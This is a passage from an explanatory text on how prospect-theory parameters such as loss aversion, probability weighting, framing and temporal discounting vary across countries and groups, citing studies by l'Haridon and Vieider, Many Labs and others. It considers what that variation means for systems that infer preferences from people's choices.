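Finding an effect in the same direction is also weak evidence that it is the same size. One problem offers 5 for certain or a 0.1 per cent chance of 5,000. Both options are worth 5 on average, so anyone who overweights small probabilities even slightly should take the gamble. With δ at 1 and no curvature in the value function, someone with a likelihood sensitivity of 0.95 values the gamble at about 9, and someone with a sensitivity of 0.5 values it at about 360. Both people choose the gamble, which counts towards a successful replication. But if a learner used one person's sensitivity to infer how much the other values a lottery prize from the price they would pay for a ticket, it would be wrong by a factor of nearly 40.

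The share of people who take the gamble doesn't show how strong the anomaly is either. If 60 per cent take it, the participants may have a strong anomaly and choose erratically, or a slight one and choose consistently. Similarly, the effects in the replication may be smaller because the anomaly was weaker or because people answering online were less careful than the original participants.

None of the 17 problems combined a possible gain with a possible loss, so λ cancels out, as it does for most of the gambles in the 1992 experiment. The replication therefore provides no estimate of loss aversion for any country.

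### Measuring the parameters with real money

L'Haridon and Vieider designed their experiment to estimate the parameters. They recruited 2,939 students in 30 countries, mostly at one large public university per country, and ran the sessions on paper between September 2011 and October 2012. They converted the stakes at purchasing power parity, so the prizes bought roughly the same amount everywhere. A session lasted about an hour, and a student who always chose the option with the higher average payoff could expect to earn about €18.

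Each student valued 27 gambles that involved only gains or only losses. For a one-in-eight chance of €20, for example, the student saw a list of sure amounts rising in equal steps from €0 to €20, and marked where they began to prefer the sure amount to the gamble. The gamble's certainty equivalent is the midpoint between the last sure amount the student refused and the first they accepted. After the session, the experimenters drew one choice at random and paid it out. Any losses came out of money that students had received for the purpose, so they could not lose their own money.

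Varying the probabilities makes it possible to estimate the weighting curve. Over the whole sample, likelihood sensitivity γ was 0.60 for gains and 0.64 for losses, and the elevation parameter δ was 0.91 for gains and 0.94 for losses. These values imply that a typical student would value the one-in-eight chance of €20 at €4.88, nearly double its average return of €2.50, and a seven-in-eight chance of €20 at €15.26, below its average return of €17.50.

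Loss aversion came from one further question, in which students chose between nothing and a coin flip with a fixed prize and a varying loss. If x is the prize and y is the largest loss a student will accept, then:

λ = (w⁺(0.5) · x) / (w⁻(0.5) · y)

The global estimate of λ was 1.94. One question per student is enough to calculate λ because the weights come from the other gambles, but any error in those weights carries over into λ.

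### National income

The parameters varied systematically with national income. L'Haridon and Vieider regressed each one on the logarithm of income per head, and their equations imply these values for a rich country and a much poorer one:

| Parameter | At US income | At a tenth of US income |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity γ, gains | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity γ, losses | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Elevation δ, gains (higher means more cautious) | 1.01 | 0.86 |
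| Elevation δ, losses (higher means less cautious) | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Loss aversion λ | 1.61 | 2.06 |
| Size of random errors, as a share of the gap between outcomes | 0.16 | 0.23 |

Students in poorer countries responded less to changes in probability, made larger random errors and took more risks on average, especially with gains. They were also more loss-averse. Their greater risk tolerance was surprising because, within a country, richer people usually take more risks than poorer ones.

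University students in a poor country may come from its richest families, so l'Haridon and Vieider compared their Ethiopian results with a separate study that used the same type of task on a representative sample of rural Ethiopians. The villagers' attitudes to risk resembled those of the students in Addis Ababa, and both groups were more risk-tolerant than the Western students. This is good evidence that family wealth does not explain the students' risk tolerance in Ethiopia, the poorest country in the sample, but l'Haridon and Vieider did not run the same check in most of the other countries.

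The link with income also held after controls for geography, the quality of institutions, the origins of the legal system and genetic diversity. The margins of error are probably too narrow, though, because the regressions allow for related answers from the same student but not for similarities between students in the same country. National income takes only 30 values in these data, however many students there are.

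### From Germany to Ethiopia

*Supplement to “All over the map”* (L'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) lists estimates for each country as differences from the United States, where λ is 1.607. The difference for Germany is −0.141, which gives a λ of 1.47, and the difference for Ethiopia is 0.850, which gives 2.46. These figures are for men, because the regression adjusts for gender separately, but the values for women are only 0.03 lower. The table shows the same calculation for several countries.

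| Country | Income per head, 2011 | γ, gains | δ, gains | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $48,442 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| Germany | $39,414 | 0.74 | 1.06 | 1.47 |
| United Kingdom | $36,511 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 2.86 |
| China | $8,442 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.71 |
| India | $3,650 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 2.52 |
| Vietnam | $3,435 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.82 |
| Ethiopia | $1,116 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 2.46 |

The textbook loss-aversion value of 2.25 came from Californian students, but in these data it fits Ethiopians better than Americans. Germany falls just below the threshold of 1.5, so assuming 2.25 would make a learner slightly less accurate about a typical German student than making no correction. In Ethiopia, the same correction would remove nearly all of the error.

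National income does not reliably predict the λ of any single country. The British λ is one of the highest in the experiment, while Vietnam, with less than a tenth of Britain's income per head, has a λ close to China's. The British figure comes from 80 students at King's College London, 70 per cent of whom studied economics, so it may describe that group better than Britain as a whole.

Ethiopian students look both more tolerant of risk and more averse to losses than German students. The formula for λ shows how this can happen. The estimates for the two countries imply that a German student gives an even chance of a gain a weight of 0.45 and an even chance of a loss a weight of 0.50, while an Ethiopian student gives them weights of 0.55 and 0.44. An even chance of winning €20 is therefore worth €8.94 to the German student and €11.09 to the Ethiopian student. But on a coin flip that could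 win €20, the German student will accept a possible loss of up to about €12.10, and the Ethiopian student only up to about €10.20.

The two students behave quite similarly on that coin flip, although their values of λ are far apart. Dividing the prize by the largest acceptable loss gives 1.65 for the German and 1.96 for the Ethiopian. The probability weights account for the rest of the gap between their λ values of 1.47 and 2.46, which is about two thirds of it on a log scale. The Ethiopian's weights make the gamble so attractive that only a high λ can explain why he doesn't accept a larger loss.

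This matters when a learner is calibrated with coin flips, as in Elena's case. A developer who ignored probability weighting would assume a λ of 1.96 for the Ethiopian student. Giving up time for a certain payment involves no probabilities, so if l'Haridon and Vieider's model is right and the same λ applies to time, the learner would overstate the value of his half hour by about a quarter.

The estimates also depend on the shape of the value function. When l'Haridon and Vieider allowed it to curve, λ fell to about 1.1 in Germany and 2.2 in Ethiopia. The gap between the countries and the link with income remained. However, the German figure had been at the edge of the range where a correction of 2.25 helps, and it was now well outside that range.

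### How much a country says about a person

L'Haridon and Vieider calculated how much of the variation between individuals a developer would capture by assigning each user the correct average for their country. Country accounts for over 30 per cent of the variance in likelihood sensitivity, and for a similar share in loss aversion and in the size of random errors. It accounts for only 13.3 per cent of the variance in the elevation parameter for gains and 6.4 per cent for losses.

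A share of 30 per cent is large for a single fact about a person, but most of the uncertainty remains. The standard deviation of λ within a typical country would still be about 84 per cent of that in the whole sample. λ varied widely across the sample, with a median of 2 and 94 per cent of the estimated distribution between 1 and 5. The anomalies were also not universal, since 18 per cent of the distribution had a sensitivity of 1 or more for gains.

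National income, inequality, and indicators for private universities and oil-exporting countries together accounted for 43 to 70 per cent of the variation that the country averages accounted for. Where the country accounts for 30 per cent, these four variables therefore account for at most about a fifth of the variation between people.

Grades and field of study had clear but modest effects. Students with better grades responded more to probability, made smaller errors and were less loss-averse. On average, students with grades one standard deviation higher had a sensitivity to probability that was 0.028 higher for gains and 0.042 higher for losses, and a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) that was only 0.054 lower. L'Haridon and Vieider treat grades as an imperfect proxy for cognitive ability, and consider the result consistent with the view that low sensitivity is a failure of rationality.

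Students of mathematics, engineering and medicine resembled economics students. Students of other social sciences had a sensitivity about 0.10 lower for both gains and losses, perhaps because they had less training in mathematics or had chosen their subjects to avoid it. This difference is more than two thirds of the gap that the income equation predicts for gains between the United States and a country with a tenth of its income. No field differed significantly from economics in loss aversion.

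Comparisons between countries are less secure because students' field of study had an effect and the mix of fields varied. Economics students made up 92 per cent of the students in Nicaragua and none of those in Cambodia. Some of the difference in sensitivity between two countries may therefore come from what the students were studying. The differences in λ are harder to explain this way.

Adding personal characteristics such as gender, age, height, grades and subject to the country averages barely increased the share of variance explained. A system that had all these data on a student could still infer little about that student's parameters.

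### Culture or income

The main alternative to national income as an explanation is culture, which researchers usually measure with scales that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed from a survey of a multinational company's employees. The scales include individualism, avoidance of uncertainty, acceptance of unequal power ("power distance"), and "masculinity", which covers attitudes such as the belief that careers matter more for men.

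Rieger, Wang and Hens (2015), in *Risk Preferences Around the World*, surveyed economics students in 53 countries about hypothetical lotteries. In every country, the average respondent avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses. Risk aversion differed significantly between countries and was related to individualism, uncertainty avoidance and economic conditions.

Rieger, Wang and Hens (2017) later estimated the parameters of prospect theory for each country in *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey*. They report that the differences between countries were "to some extent robust" and related to both economic and cultural factors. They dropped two lotteries from the estimation, including one for which 20 per cent of respondents gave answers inconsistent with preferring more money to less. They also excluded five countries with unstable estimates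 from part of the analysis.

Wang, Rieger and Hens (2020), in *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion*, found that individualism, power distance and masculinity went with greater loss aversion across 53 countries. Loss aversion seemed much less connected to macroeconomic variables.

L'Haridon and Vieider criticise the design of this survey. It asked people how much they would pay for a chance of a gain, and how much they would accept when facing a possible loss. Someone who pays for a lottery ticket may feel the price as a loss, so a question meant to concern only gains becomes one about both gains and losses, and loss aversion distorts the measure of risk aversion. The survey also framed its gain and loss questions differently, which makes the answers hard to compare.

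Rieger and colleagues also used too few lotteries to estimate the whole model, so they had to fit a weighting curve with one parameter and assume that it was the same for gains and losses. Such a curve cannot separate sensitivity from elevation, although both vary with national income in l'Haridon and Vieider's data. If a country differs from others mainly in elevation, the estimation has to represent that difference as a change in sensitivity, in the curvature of the value function or in λ.

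L'Haridon and Vieider tested Hofstede's scales on their own data and found that they explained almost nothing. Higher masculinity was associated with greater loss aversion, in agreement with Wang and colleagues, but individualism and power distance had no significant effect on it. Uncertainty avoidance was only weakly linked to caution about gains.

This test is weaker evidence against the cultural explanation than it seems. L'Haridon and Vieider measured each student's cultural attitudes with a questionnaire and included a separate term for every country in the regression. Those terms absorb all differences between national averages, so the regression only compares students within the same country, such as an individualistic student in Ho Chi Minh City with a less individualistic one at the same university. Wang and colleagues' claim is about differences between individualistic and collectivist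 countries, which this regression cannot detect.

The two groups also define loss aversion differently. Wang and colleagues used a ratio of gains to losses that does not adjust for probability weighting, like the ratios of 1.65 and 1.96 calculated above for Germany and Ethiopia. Germany and Ethiopia differ by a factor of 1.2 on that measure, compared with 1.7 on l'Haridon and Vieider's λ. The simple ratio could therefore show a weaker link with income even in the same data. This may explain part of the disagreement, though not why culture should predict the ratio.

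*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 80,000 people in representative samples from 76 countries and found that willingness to take risks differs substantially between countries. L'Haridon and Vieider note that, in an analysis of these data, this willingness correlated strongly with genetic diversity and much more weakly with income, the reverse of their own result. They suggest that answers to a general question about willingness to take risks reflect more than attitudes to gambles with known odds.

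Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, have since compared several international datasets. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a research blog's summary of this work, reports that the combined data cover 116 countries and that the ranking of countries is highly stable across representative samples. The differences are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one questionnaire. However, a learner cannot get a value for λ, γ or δ from a country's rank on overall willingness to take risks.

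### The family as a cushion

An earlier explanation for differences between China and the United States is based on what happens to people after they lose. In *Cross-National Differences in Risk Preference and Lay Predictions*, Hsee and Weber (1999) gave students in Chicago and Shanghai hypothetical choices between sure amounts and coin flips. On a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 8, the Americans averaged 3.41 and the Chinese 4.23. Students in both countries had predicted that Americans would take more risks.

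Hsee and Weber proposed that Chinese families cushion financial losses, because relatives in a collectivist society are more likely to help someone who loses money. They tested this with another 131 students. The Chinese students took more risks than the Americans with investments, but not when choosing an essay topic or a headache remedy, where relatives could do little to repair a bad outcome. The Chinese students also named more people they could ask for financial help, an average of 6.47 against the Americans' 3.41, but about the same number for emotional support. After Hsee and Weber adjusted for the number of financial helpers, the effect of nationality was no longer statistically significant.

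The adjustment supports the cushion explanation, but the evidence is correlational and comes from a small sample. Although the remaining difference is no longer statistically significant, it may not be zero. The contrast between financial and other decisions is more useful because it counts against the idea that Chinese students simply misunderstood the probabilities or used the response scale differently.

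In *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, Weber and Hsee (1998) asked students in China, Poland, Germany and the United States to price 12 hypothetical investments and rate their riskiness from 0 to 100. The investments were worth $682 on average. Chinese students offered $487, Polish students $352 and American students $320, with German students close to the Americans. The average risk ratings were 42 in China, 47 in Poland and Germany, and 52 in the United States. In every country, a similar majority of students offered less for the investments they considered riskier. Weber and Hsee concluded that the Chinese saw less risk rather than liking it more, as one would expect if relatives bore some of the losses.

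They also considered an economic explanation, under which Poland and China should resemble each other because both were moving from central planning to markets. The Polish offers were much closer to the American ones, which counts against this explanation. But l'Haridon and Vieider point out that the results also fit differences in national income. Their figures for 2011 put China lowest, then Poland, Germany and the United States, which is also the order of the risk ratings. Because the orders match, we can't separate the two explanations using these four countries alone.

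In the larger experiment, δ for gains is 0.96 in China, 0.95 in Japan and 0.95 in France, so students in the three countries are about equally cautious at a given sensitivity. This similarity is hard to reconcile with a simple income explanation, because Japan and France have about four times China's income per head. It is also hard to reconcile with the cushion hypothesis, because France is more individualistic than China. India, with less than half of China's income per head, has a δ of 0.97 and fits neither explanation well.

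The idea that relatives help people recover from losses also predicts that people in collectivist countries give losses less weight. Wang and colleagues found more loss aversion in more individualist countries, which fits this prediction. L'Haridon and Vieider's results are harder to reconcile with it, because they found that loss aversion (λ) was higher in poorer countries, many of which are collectivist, and no lower in China than in the United States.

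The gap between China and the United States was also much smaller in l'Haridon and Vieider's experiment than in Weber and Hsee's study, where the Chinese offered 52 per cent more. From l'Haridon and Vieider's estimates, an even chance of €20 is worth €9.61 to a Chinese student and €9.13 to an American one, a difference of 5 per cent. The tasks are not equivalent, since Weber and Hsee asked for buying prices for imaginary investments that could lose thousands of dollars. A cushion may matter more for losses of that size than for a few euros.

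Income accounts for the pattern across many countries better than the cushion does, but nobody has shown how income produces it. Hsee and Weber have evidence for a specific mechanism, but mainly from one pair of countries. The two explanations are compatible but have different implications for a learner. If the cushion explanation is right, an American student with few relatives to call on is a little like Maria and has a good reason to be more careful, so a learner should not treat that caution as a bias.

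### The same shape in different sizes

Students in all 30 countries of l'Haridon and Vieider's experiment showed likelihood insensitivity with gains. They became less willing to take a risk as the probability of winning rose, and sensitivity was below 0.9 in every country. National estimates of loss aversion (λ) were also all above 1. Results were least consistent for losses. Students in Guatemala weighted the probabilities of losses almost exactly as stated, while those in Cambodia and Nigeria were extremely insensitive to them. Rieger and colleagues extended the broad pattern to 53 countries, where they found caution with gains and risk-seeking with losses, though their measurements were weaker.

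The sizes varied enough to matter to a learner. National estimates of λ run from 1.47 in Germany to 2.88 in Nicaragua. If the model is right and λ carries over to the goods in question, using a common λ in the formula for comparing Elena with Jonas would distort a comparison between typical students in these two countries by a factor of nearly two.

Even the direction of the correction for probability weighting can differ between countries. Students in all these countries overweight small chances of a gain and underweight large ones, but the probability at which overweighting changes to underweighting varies by country. Based on the national estimates, it is about 29 per cent in Germany and 64 per cent in Ethiopia. German students therefore underweight an even chance of a gain, while Ethiopian students overweight it.

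Suppose a German student and an Ethiopian student are each willing to pay at most €10 for an even chance of winning a coat. Leaving aside any loss aversion towards the price, the German values the coat at €22.40 and the Ethiopian at €18.00. A learner without a bias model would infer €20 for both. If it applied the German weighting curve to everyone, its estimate for the Ethiopian would rise to €22.40, further from the true €18.00, even though both students share the same S-shaped anomaly.

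## Framing, ownership, delay and learned context across countries

The German and Ethiopian students differed in how they valued gambles with stated odds, but people rarely face such gambles outside laboratories and casinos. People more often compare prices, wait for money, part with things they own, or choose between options they have tried before. Their choices in these situations show other anomalies, some of which vary much less between populations than others.

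### A trip to save five dollars

In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a shopper is about to buy one item for $15 and another for $125, and can save $5 on one of them by travelling 20 minutes to another branch of the store. When the discount applied to the cheap item, 68 per cent of people said they would make the trip, compared with 29 per cent when it applied to the expensive one. The trip and the saving are the same in both versions. A learner that ignored the anomaly would infer that the first group put a lower value on 20 minutes of their time.

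Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment with newer goods and prices in *Many Labs 2*, a replication project with 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Of the 7,228 people who answered this problem, 49 per cent would travel for the discount on the cheap item and 32 per cent for the discount on the expensive one. The difference between the two groups was 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.45).

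The effect hardly varied between samples. I², which estimates the share of variation between samples that goes beyond sampling error, was 6 per cent. Klein and colleagues also scored each country on how WEIRD it is and found no significant difference in the effect between samples above and below the average score (p = 0.23). This split is coarse because the lower group mixes countries with little in common, but I² does not depend on it.

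Only 45 per cent of the samples showed a statistically significant effect on their own. An effect of the same size everywhere would produce a similar figure, because the samples averaged about 130 people and roughly half of samples that size would reach significance. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the anomaly exists in some places and not in others.

A single correction is therefore the better choice for this anomaly. In the pooled data, moving the discount to the cheap item doubles the odds that someone will travel. A developer who estimated this factor separately from 130 local people would get a figure below 1.4 or above 2.9 about a third of the time because of sampling error alone.

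### Values learned in context

Suppose a commuter's old office was near two poor cafés, of which A was the better. Her new office is near two excellent cafés, of which B is the worse. If she remembers A as a good choice and B as a bad one, she may pick A when both cafés open branches at her station, although she would enjoy B more. A learner that watches her will infer that she prefers A.

Anllo, Bavard and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, tested for this mistake with 561 people in countries including the United States, Israel, Morocco and India. Each participant chose between abstract symbols, eight in all, arranged in four fixed pairs. In two pairs, each symbol gave either 10 points or nothing, and in the other two, either 1 point or nothing. One symbol in every pair gave points 75 per cent of the time and the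 other 25 per cent. Participants saw both symbols' results after each choice. After 120 choices, the experimenters rearranged the pairs and stopped showing the results.

During learning, participants picked the better symbol about 80 per cent of the time, whether the prize was 10 points or 1. The key choice after the rearrangement was between a symbol that had given 10 points a quarter of the time (an average of 2.5) and one that had given 1 point three quarters of the time (an average of 0.75). Participants chose the more valuable symbol only 33 per cent of the time overall, and less than half the time in every country. That symbol had been the worse one in its original pair, whereas the other had been the better one in its pair.

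When the same people later made the same choice with the prizes and odds printed on cards, they chose the more valuable option about 60 per cent of the time, so dislike of risk does not explain their earlier choices.

Another possible explanation is that people who learn odds from experience often give rare events too little weight. But this would reverse the choice only if people gave a 25 per cent chance less than a tenth of the weight of a 75 per cent chance, rather than the third that the probabilities imply. Anllo and colleagues note that experiments usually find much smaller distortions. Underweighting also would not explain why people learned equally well for large and small prizes.

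Anllo and colleagues found that choices in the printed lotteries differed clearly by country, while the key choice after learning showed no significant differences between countries. One test across all the rearranged pairs was just significant (P = 0.049), but they discounted it because their statistical comparisons favoured a model without country.

Anllo and colleagues summarised choices in both tasks with a parameter ν, which makes a 10-point prize count as 10ν points. The key choice reverses when ν is below 0.3, because 0.25 × 10ν is then less than 0.75. In the learning task, ν did not differ significantly between countries (P = 0.066). In the lottery task, the median ranged from 0.28 in Chile to 0.62 in Israel. A 25 per cent chance of 10 points is therefore worth 0.7 points to the median Chilean participant and 1.55 to the median Israeli, so only the Israeli would choose it over a guaranteed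 point.

The two versions of ν were almost uncorrelated across individuals (0.08), so a developer can't use someone's answers about lotteries to correct for what that person learned in context.

The evidence that the mistake is equally common across countries is weaker than the evidence that it occurs in every country studied. Each country had about 50 participants, nearly all university-educated. If the true national rates had a standard deviation of five percentage points, a test with samples of this size would detect country differences about four times in five. It would often miss smaller differences. Anllo and colleagues called the anomaly "hardcoded" in the abstract of their preprint, *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (2023), but in the journal abstract they say only that it is consistently present across countries.

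Individuals differed far more than countries did. The standard deviation between people on the key choice was about 30 percentage points. Each person made that choice 30 times, so chance alone would account for only about 9 points. The average correction may therefore suit all 11 countries but be wrong for many people in each.

Context can also distort judgements of options that people only read about. In another of the *Many Labs 2* experiments, participants imagined a goodbye present from a friend. They judged the friend more generous for giving an expensive scarf than for giving a cheap coat, even though the coat cost slightly more. The effect was large, with a d of 0.78, and its size varied between samples, with an I² of 65 per cent. WEIRDness does not seem to account for much of this variation, since the difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples was not significant once Klein and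 colleagues allowed for the number of tests they had run.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known test of framing by gains and losses is the disease problem, also from 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the country acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. In the original study, 72 per cent of participants chose the certain programme when it was described this way, but only 22 per cent chose it when the description was "400 people will die".

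The first *Many Labs* project, in 2014, found a d of about 0.6 for this problem and little variation between its 36 samples, but more than 70 per cent of participants were American. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports a d of 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries, surveyed between March and May 2020. If choices under the two wordings were equally far from an even split, in opposite directions, an effect of this size would mean that 65 per cent chose the certain programme under one wording and 35 per cent under the other.

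In this broader sample, the size of the effect clearly differed between countries. The test statistic for these differences was 315, compared with an expected average of 46 if the effect were the same everywhere. A rough calculation from that statistic and the sample sizes gives a standard deviation between countries of about 0.13, which would put the effect between 0.4 and 0.95 in most countries. Applying the same correction in every country would then adjust in the right direction almost everywhere, but typically by about a fifth too much or too little.

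It is hard to predict which countries need a larger correction. People in richer countries chose the certain programme more often, which is consistent with l'Haridon and Vieider's finding that people in these countries take fewer risks. But national income was not significantly related to the size of the framing effect. People who were more stressed or more worried about the virus showed slightly larger framing effects.

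Some of the apparent differences between countries may not last. Among Americans, d was 0.63 in the earlier project and 0.75 during the pandemic. That gap is nearly as large as the estimated standard deviation between countries. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because Rachev and colleagues recruited through social media. Still, a national figure from spring 2020 is a doubtful basis for a permanent correction.

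The disease problem is also a poor guide to framing in other settings. Charles Dorison and colleagues tested two versions of a health message about COVID-19 in 84 countries. According to *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset*, one version told people that there was "so much to gain" and that four steps could protect them and others, while the other warned that there was "so much to lose" if they did not take them. The warning raised anxiety but did not change people's intentions, their attitudes to policy or how much information they sought, according to Rachev and colleagues' summary.

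Suppose a health app shows the warning and then asks users whether they will follow the advice. If its developers assumed that the loss framing had inflated the answers and adjusted them downwards, they would underestimate people's willingness to comply. This correction, taken from the disease problem, would add an error in any country where the warning had no effect on intentions.

### Money now or money later

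Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested five anomalies in choices over time with 13,629 people in 61 countries. The countries were much more varied than those in the 2020 replication of prospect theory, which Ruggeri also led.

Participants first chose between receiving about a tenth of the average monthly household income immediately and receiving 10 per cent more in a year. In the United States, this meant $500 now or $550 later. Those who took the money now saw higher offers for waiting, up to $750, and those who chose to wait saw lower ones, down to $505. Further questions asked about paying money instead of receiving it, and about sums ten times larger. All the choices were hypothetical.

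The most common anomaly was gain–loss asymmetry, in which people discount future gains more than future losses. For example, someone might choose to receive $500 now rather than $550 in a year, but also choose to pay $500 now rather than $550 in a year. About 40 per cent of participants showed this anomaly, and it was the most common one in 49 of the 61 countries.

Present bias means discounting a delay more heavily when it starts now. Someone with this bias chooses $500 now over $550 in a year, but chooses $550 in two years over $500 in one year. Delay–speedup asymmetry means the choice depends on whether the $50 is presented as a reward for waiting or as a charge for getting the money early.

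The other two anomalies were rarer. Fourteen per cent of participants showed the absolute magnitude effect, meaning they became more patient when the sums were larger, even if the proportions stayed the same. Eleven per cent showed subadditivity, meaning they discounted more over two separate years than over a single two-year period.

Every anomaly appeared in every country. Differences between countries accounted for between 2 per cent (absolute magnitude) and 8 per cent (present bias) of the variance. Yet I² was above 70 per cent for every anomaly, which seems to suggest that countries differ a great deal.

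The first figure compares differences between countries with differences between individuals, whereas I² compares them with sampling error, which shrinks as samples grow. With 209 participants, the median country sample, I² would be about 80 per cent even if countries accounted for only 2 per cent of the variance. Such differences are real but small, and most of those in the 2 to 8 per cent range would be hard to detect with 50 people per country. Anllo and colleagues could therefore have missed variation between countries in the effects of learned context about as large as that in the less variable delay anomalies.

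Although the differences between countries are small, individuals need different corrections. Forty-six per cent of participants showed none of the anomalies. A learner that corrected everyone for gain–loss asymmetry would do so unnecessarily for 60 per cent of them. Using a separate correction for each of the 61 countries would hardly help, because most of the variation is between people in the same country.

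The degree of discounting varied more across countries than the anomalies did. Ruggeri and colleagues scored each person from 0 (always chose the patient option) to 19 (never chose it), and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries accounted for up to 20 per cent of the variance. People discounted more in poorer and more unequal countries, especially where inflation was very high.

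Other surveys also point to lasting differences in patience. *Universal time preference* (2021) combines several of them into one index, which ranks English-speaking countries and those of central and northern Europe as more patient. The index correlates at 0.89 with the measure of patience in Falk and colleagues' survey of 76 countries, partly because that survey is one of its sources. It correlates less strongly, at 0.69, with a measure of present bias from 53 countries.

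High inflation gives people a good reason to take the money now. If prices rise by 50 per cent a year, 750 units of local currency in a year's time will buy only what 500 buy today, so the highest offer in the experiment merely breaks even. A learner that did not account for inflation would wrongly infer that people who take the money now are impatient. If it then corrected for the supposed impatience, it might lock up the savings of someone who needs to spend them before they lose their value.

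Consistent answers do not rule out this error. Ruggeri and colleagues found that most of the anomalies were less common where inflation was higher, probably in part because people who always take the money now never contradict themselves. A developer who took few anomalies as a sign that choices reveal true preferences would put the most trust in answers from the places where inflation had the greatest distorting effect.

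### How many local answers a correction needs

If developers can measure an anomaly in a new country, they have to decide whether to use the local average or keep the international one. Let s be the share of the variance between individuals that country accounts for, and n the number of local people in the sample. With the total variance set to 1, the expected squared error in the country's average is s for the international figure and (1 − s) / n for the local one. The local figure is therefore more accurate when:

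n > (1 − s) / s

This assumes that the international average is known precisely and that the local sample is representative.

Three local people are enough for loss aversion, where the country share, s, is about 30 per cent in l'Haridon and Vieider's data. The threshold is just over four for discounting, where s is 20 per cent, and about 50 for the absolute magnitude effect, where s is 2 per cent. In practice, the threshold for the magnitude effect is higher, because a yes-or-no measure of an anomaly carries less information than a score. For learned context, an s of 3 per cent would give a threshold of 32, and a smaller s would raise it.

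Framing effects take more people to measure because each person sees only one wording, so the effect has to be estimated by comparing groups. Assuming a spread between countries of roughly 0.13, a local estimate for the disease problem needs about 300 people to become more accurate than the international one. The effect for the trip to save $5 showed so little sign of varying between countries that a local estimate might never be worth collecting.

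These thresholds apply to a country's average, not to individuals. A local sample of students may be a worse guide to a country than an international average.

### Ownership and contact with markets

The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it. Coren Apicella and colleagues (2014) tested it among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in northern Tanzania. They gave each person one of two goods at random and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half would accept. About half of the Hadza from remote camps did swap, but those with regular contact with markets and tourists mostly kept what they had.

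This contrast is larger than those in the other experiments, because the anomaly was absent in one group rather than just weaker. The groups share a language and much of their way of life, so contact with markets is a plausible cause. But Apicella and colleagues could not assign people to live near a market, and the people who live near one may differ in other ways. The finding also comes from a single experiment with a small population.

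If the finding holds, a standard correction would be badly wrong for people in the remote camps. People without the endowment effect ask for what a possession is worth to them. An automated trading service that divided the asking price by 2.25, like the learner in Elena's example, would advise them to sell for less than half that amount. A separate correction for Tanzania would not solve the problem, because both groups live there.

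## Differences by wealth, age, education and numeracy within countries

Most of the national estimates of λ above came from university students, who are younger and better educated than most of the people a learning system will serve. How well students represent their compatriots depends on how much the anomalies vary with wealth, age, education and numeracy.

### A bet that most students refuse

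In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) offered a representative sample of 1,000 American adults a real-money coin flip that would win them $10 or lose them $12, and 60 per cent took it. The bet loses a dollar on average, so anyone who weighs losses at least as heavily as gains should refuse it, unless they enjoy risk. Among 437 University of Pittsburgh students who completed almost the same online survey, 28 per cent accepted. The team also asked 87 experts, mostly economists, to predict the results. On average, they expected 31 per cent of students to accept, which was nearly right, and 30 per cent of the public, which was half the actual rate. Ten per cent of the experts would have taken the bet themselves.

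When the choice was between $5.90 for certain and an even chance of $15, 39 per cent of the public chose the gamble, compared with 49 per cent of the students, so the public did not simply like gambling more.

One choice cannot separate loss aversion from general caution, so Chapman and colleagues also asked each person 20 questions about coin flips. A program chose each question based on the earlier answers, then estimated the person's λ and the curvature of their value function. Loss-tolerant people, who give losses less weight than gains (λ below 1), made up 57 per cent of the public and 32 per cent of the students. A ten-question version gave 47 to 55 per cent for the public and 16 to 22 per cent for students. The program initially assumed that λ averaged 2.3, which if anything made loss tolerance harder to find.

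Participants received points worth $15 before the 20 questions, and any losses came out of those points, so one objection is that they were playing with somebody else's money. But a person who added the bet to the $15 would see a choice between a certain $15 and a coin flip between $25 and $3, which averages $14. Ninety per cent of the public sample avoided risk when only gains were possible, and such people should also reject that flip. A model that assumes people reason this way predicted 59 per cent of the choices correctly, against 74 per cent for the model that treats losses as losses. The students also received the points in advance, so this arrangement alone does not explain why they and the public sample behaved differently.

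These results count against correcting for loss aversion by assuming a standard λ of 2.25. That assumption does more good than harm only for people whose λ is above 1.5. At least two thirds of the American public fell below that, since only the most loss-averse third had values above 1.23. The least loss-averse third had values below 0.57. If someone with a λ of 0.57 asks for €20 to give up half an hour, they value that time at €35, but a learner that assumed 2.25 would infer €8.89.

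This calculation assumes that the λ from coin flips applies to other things, but Chapman and colleagues found reason to doubt that. Most of their participants showed the endowment effect, but its size did not correlate with their λ.

### An American survey with the opposite headline

Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from four surveys of American households, with 17,360 respondents. The surveys asked whether people would make hypothetical investments with equal chances of a gain and a loss. In the first survey, in 2010, the possible gain was $20 and the possible losses ranged from $2 to $25. In the other three, the possible gain was $100 and the possible losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. Only 25 per cent of people in these three surveys accepted the investment when the possible loss was $50, and about 4 per cent accepted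 when it was $100. The median λ was 2 in every survey.

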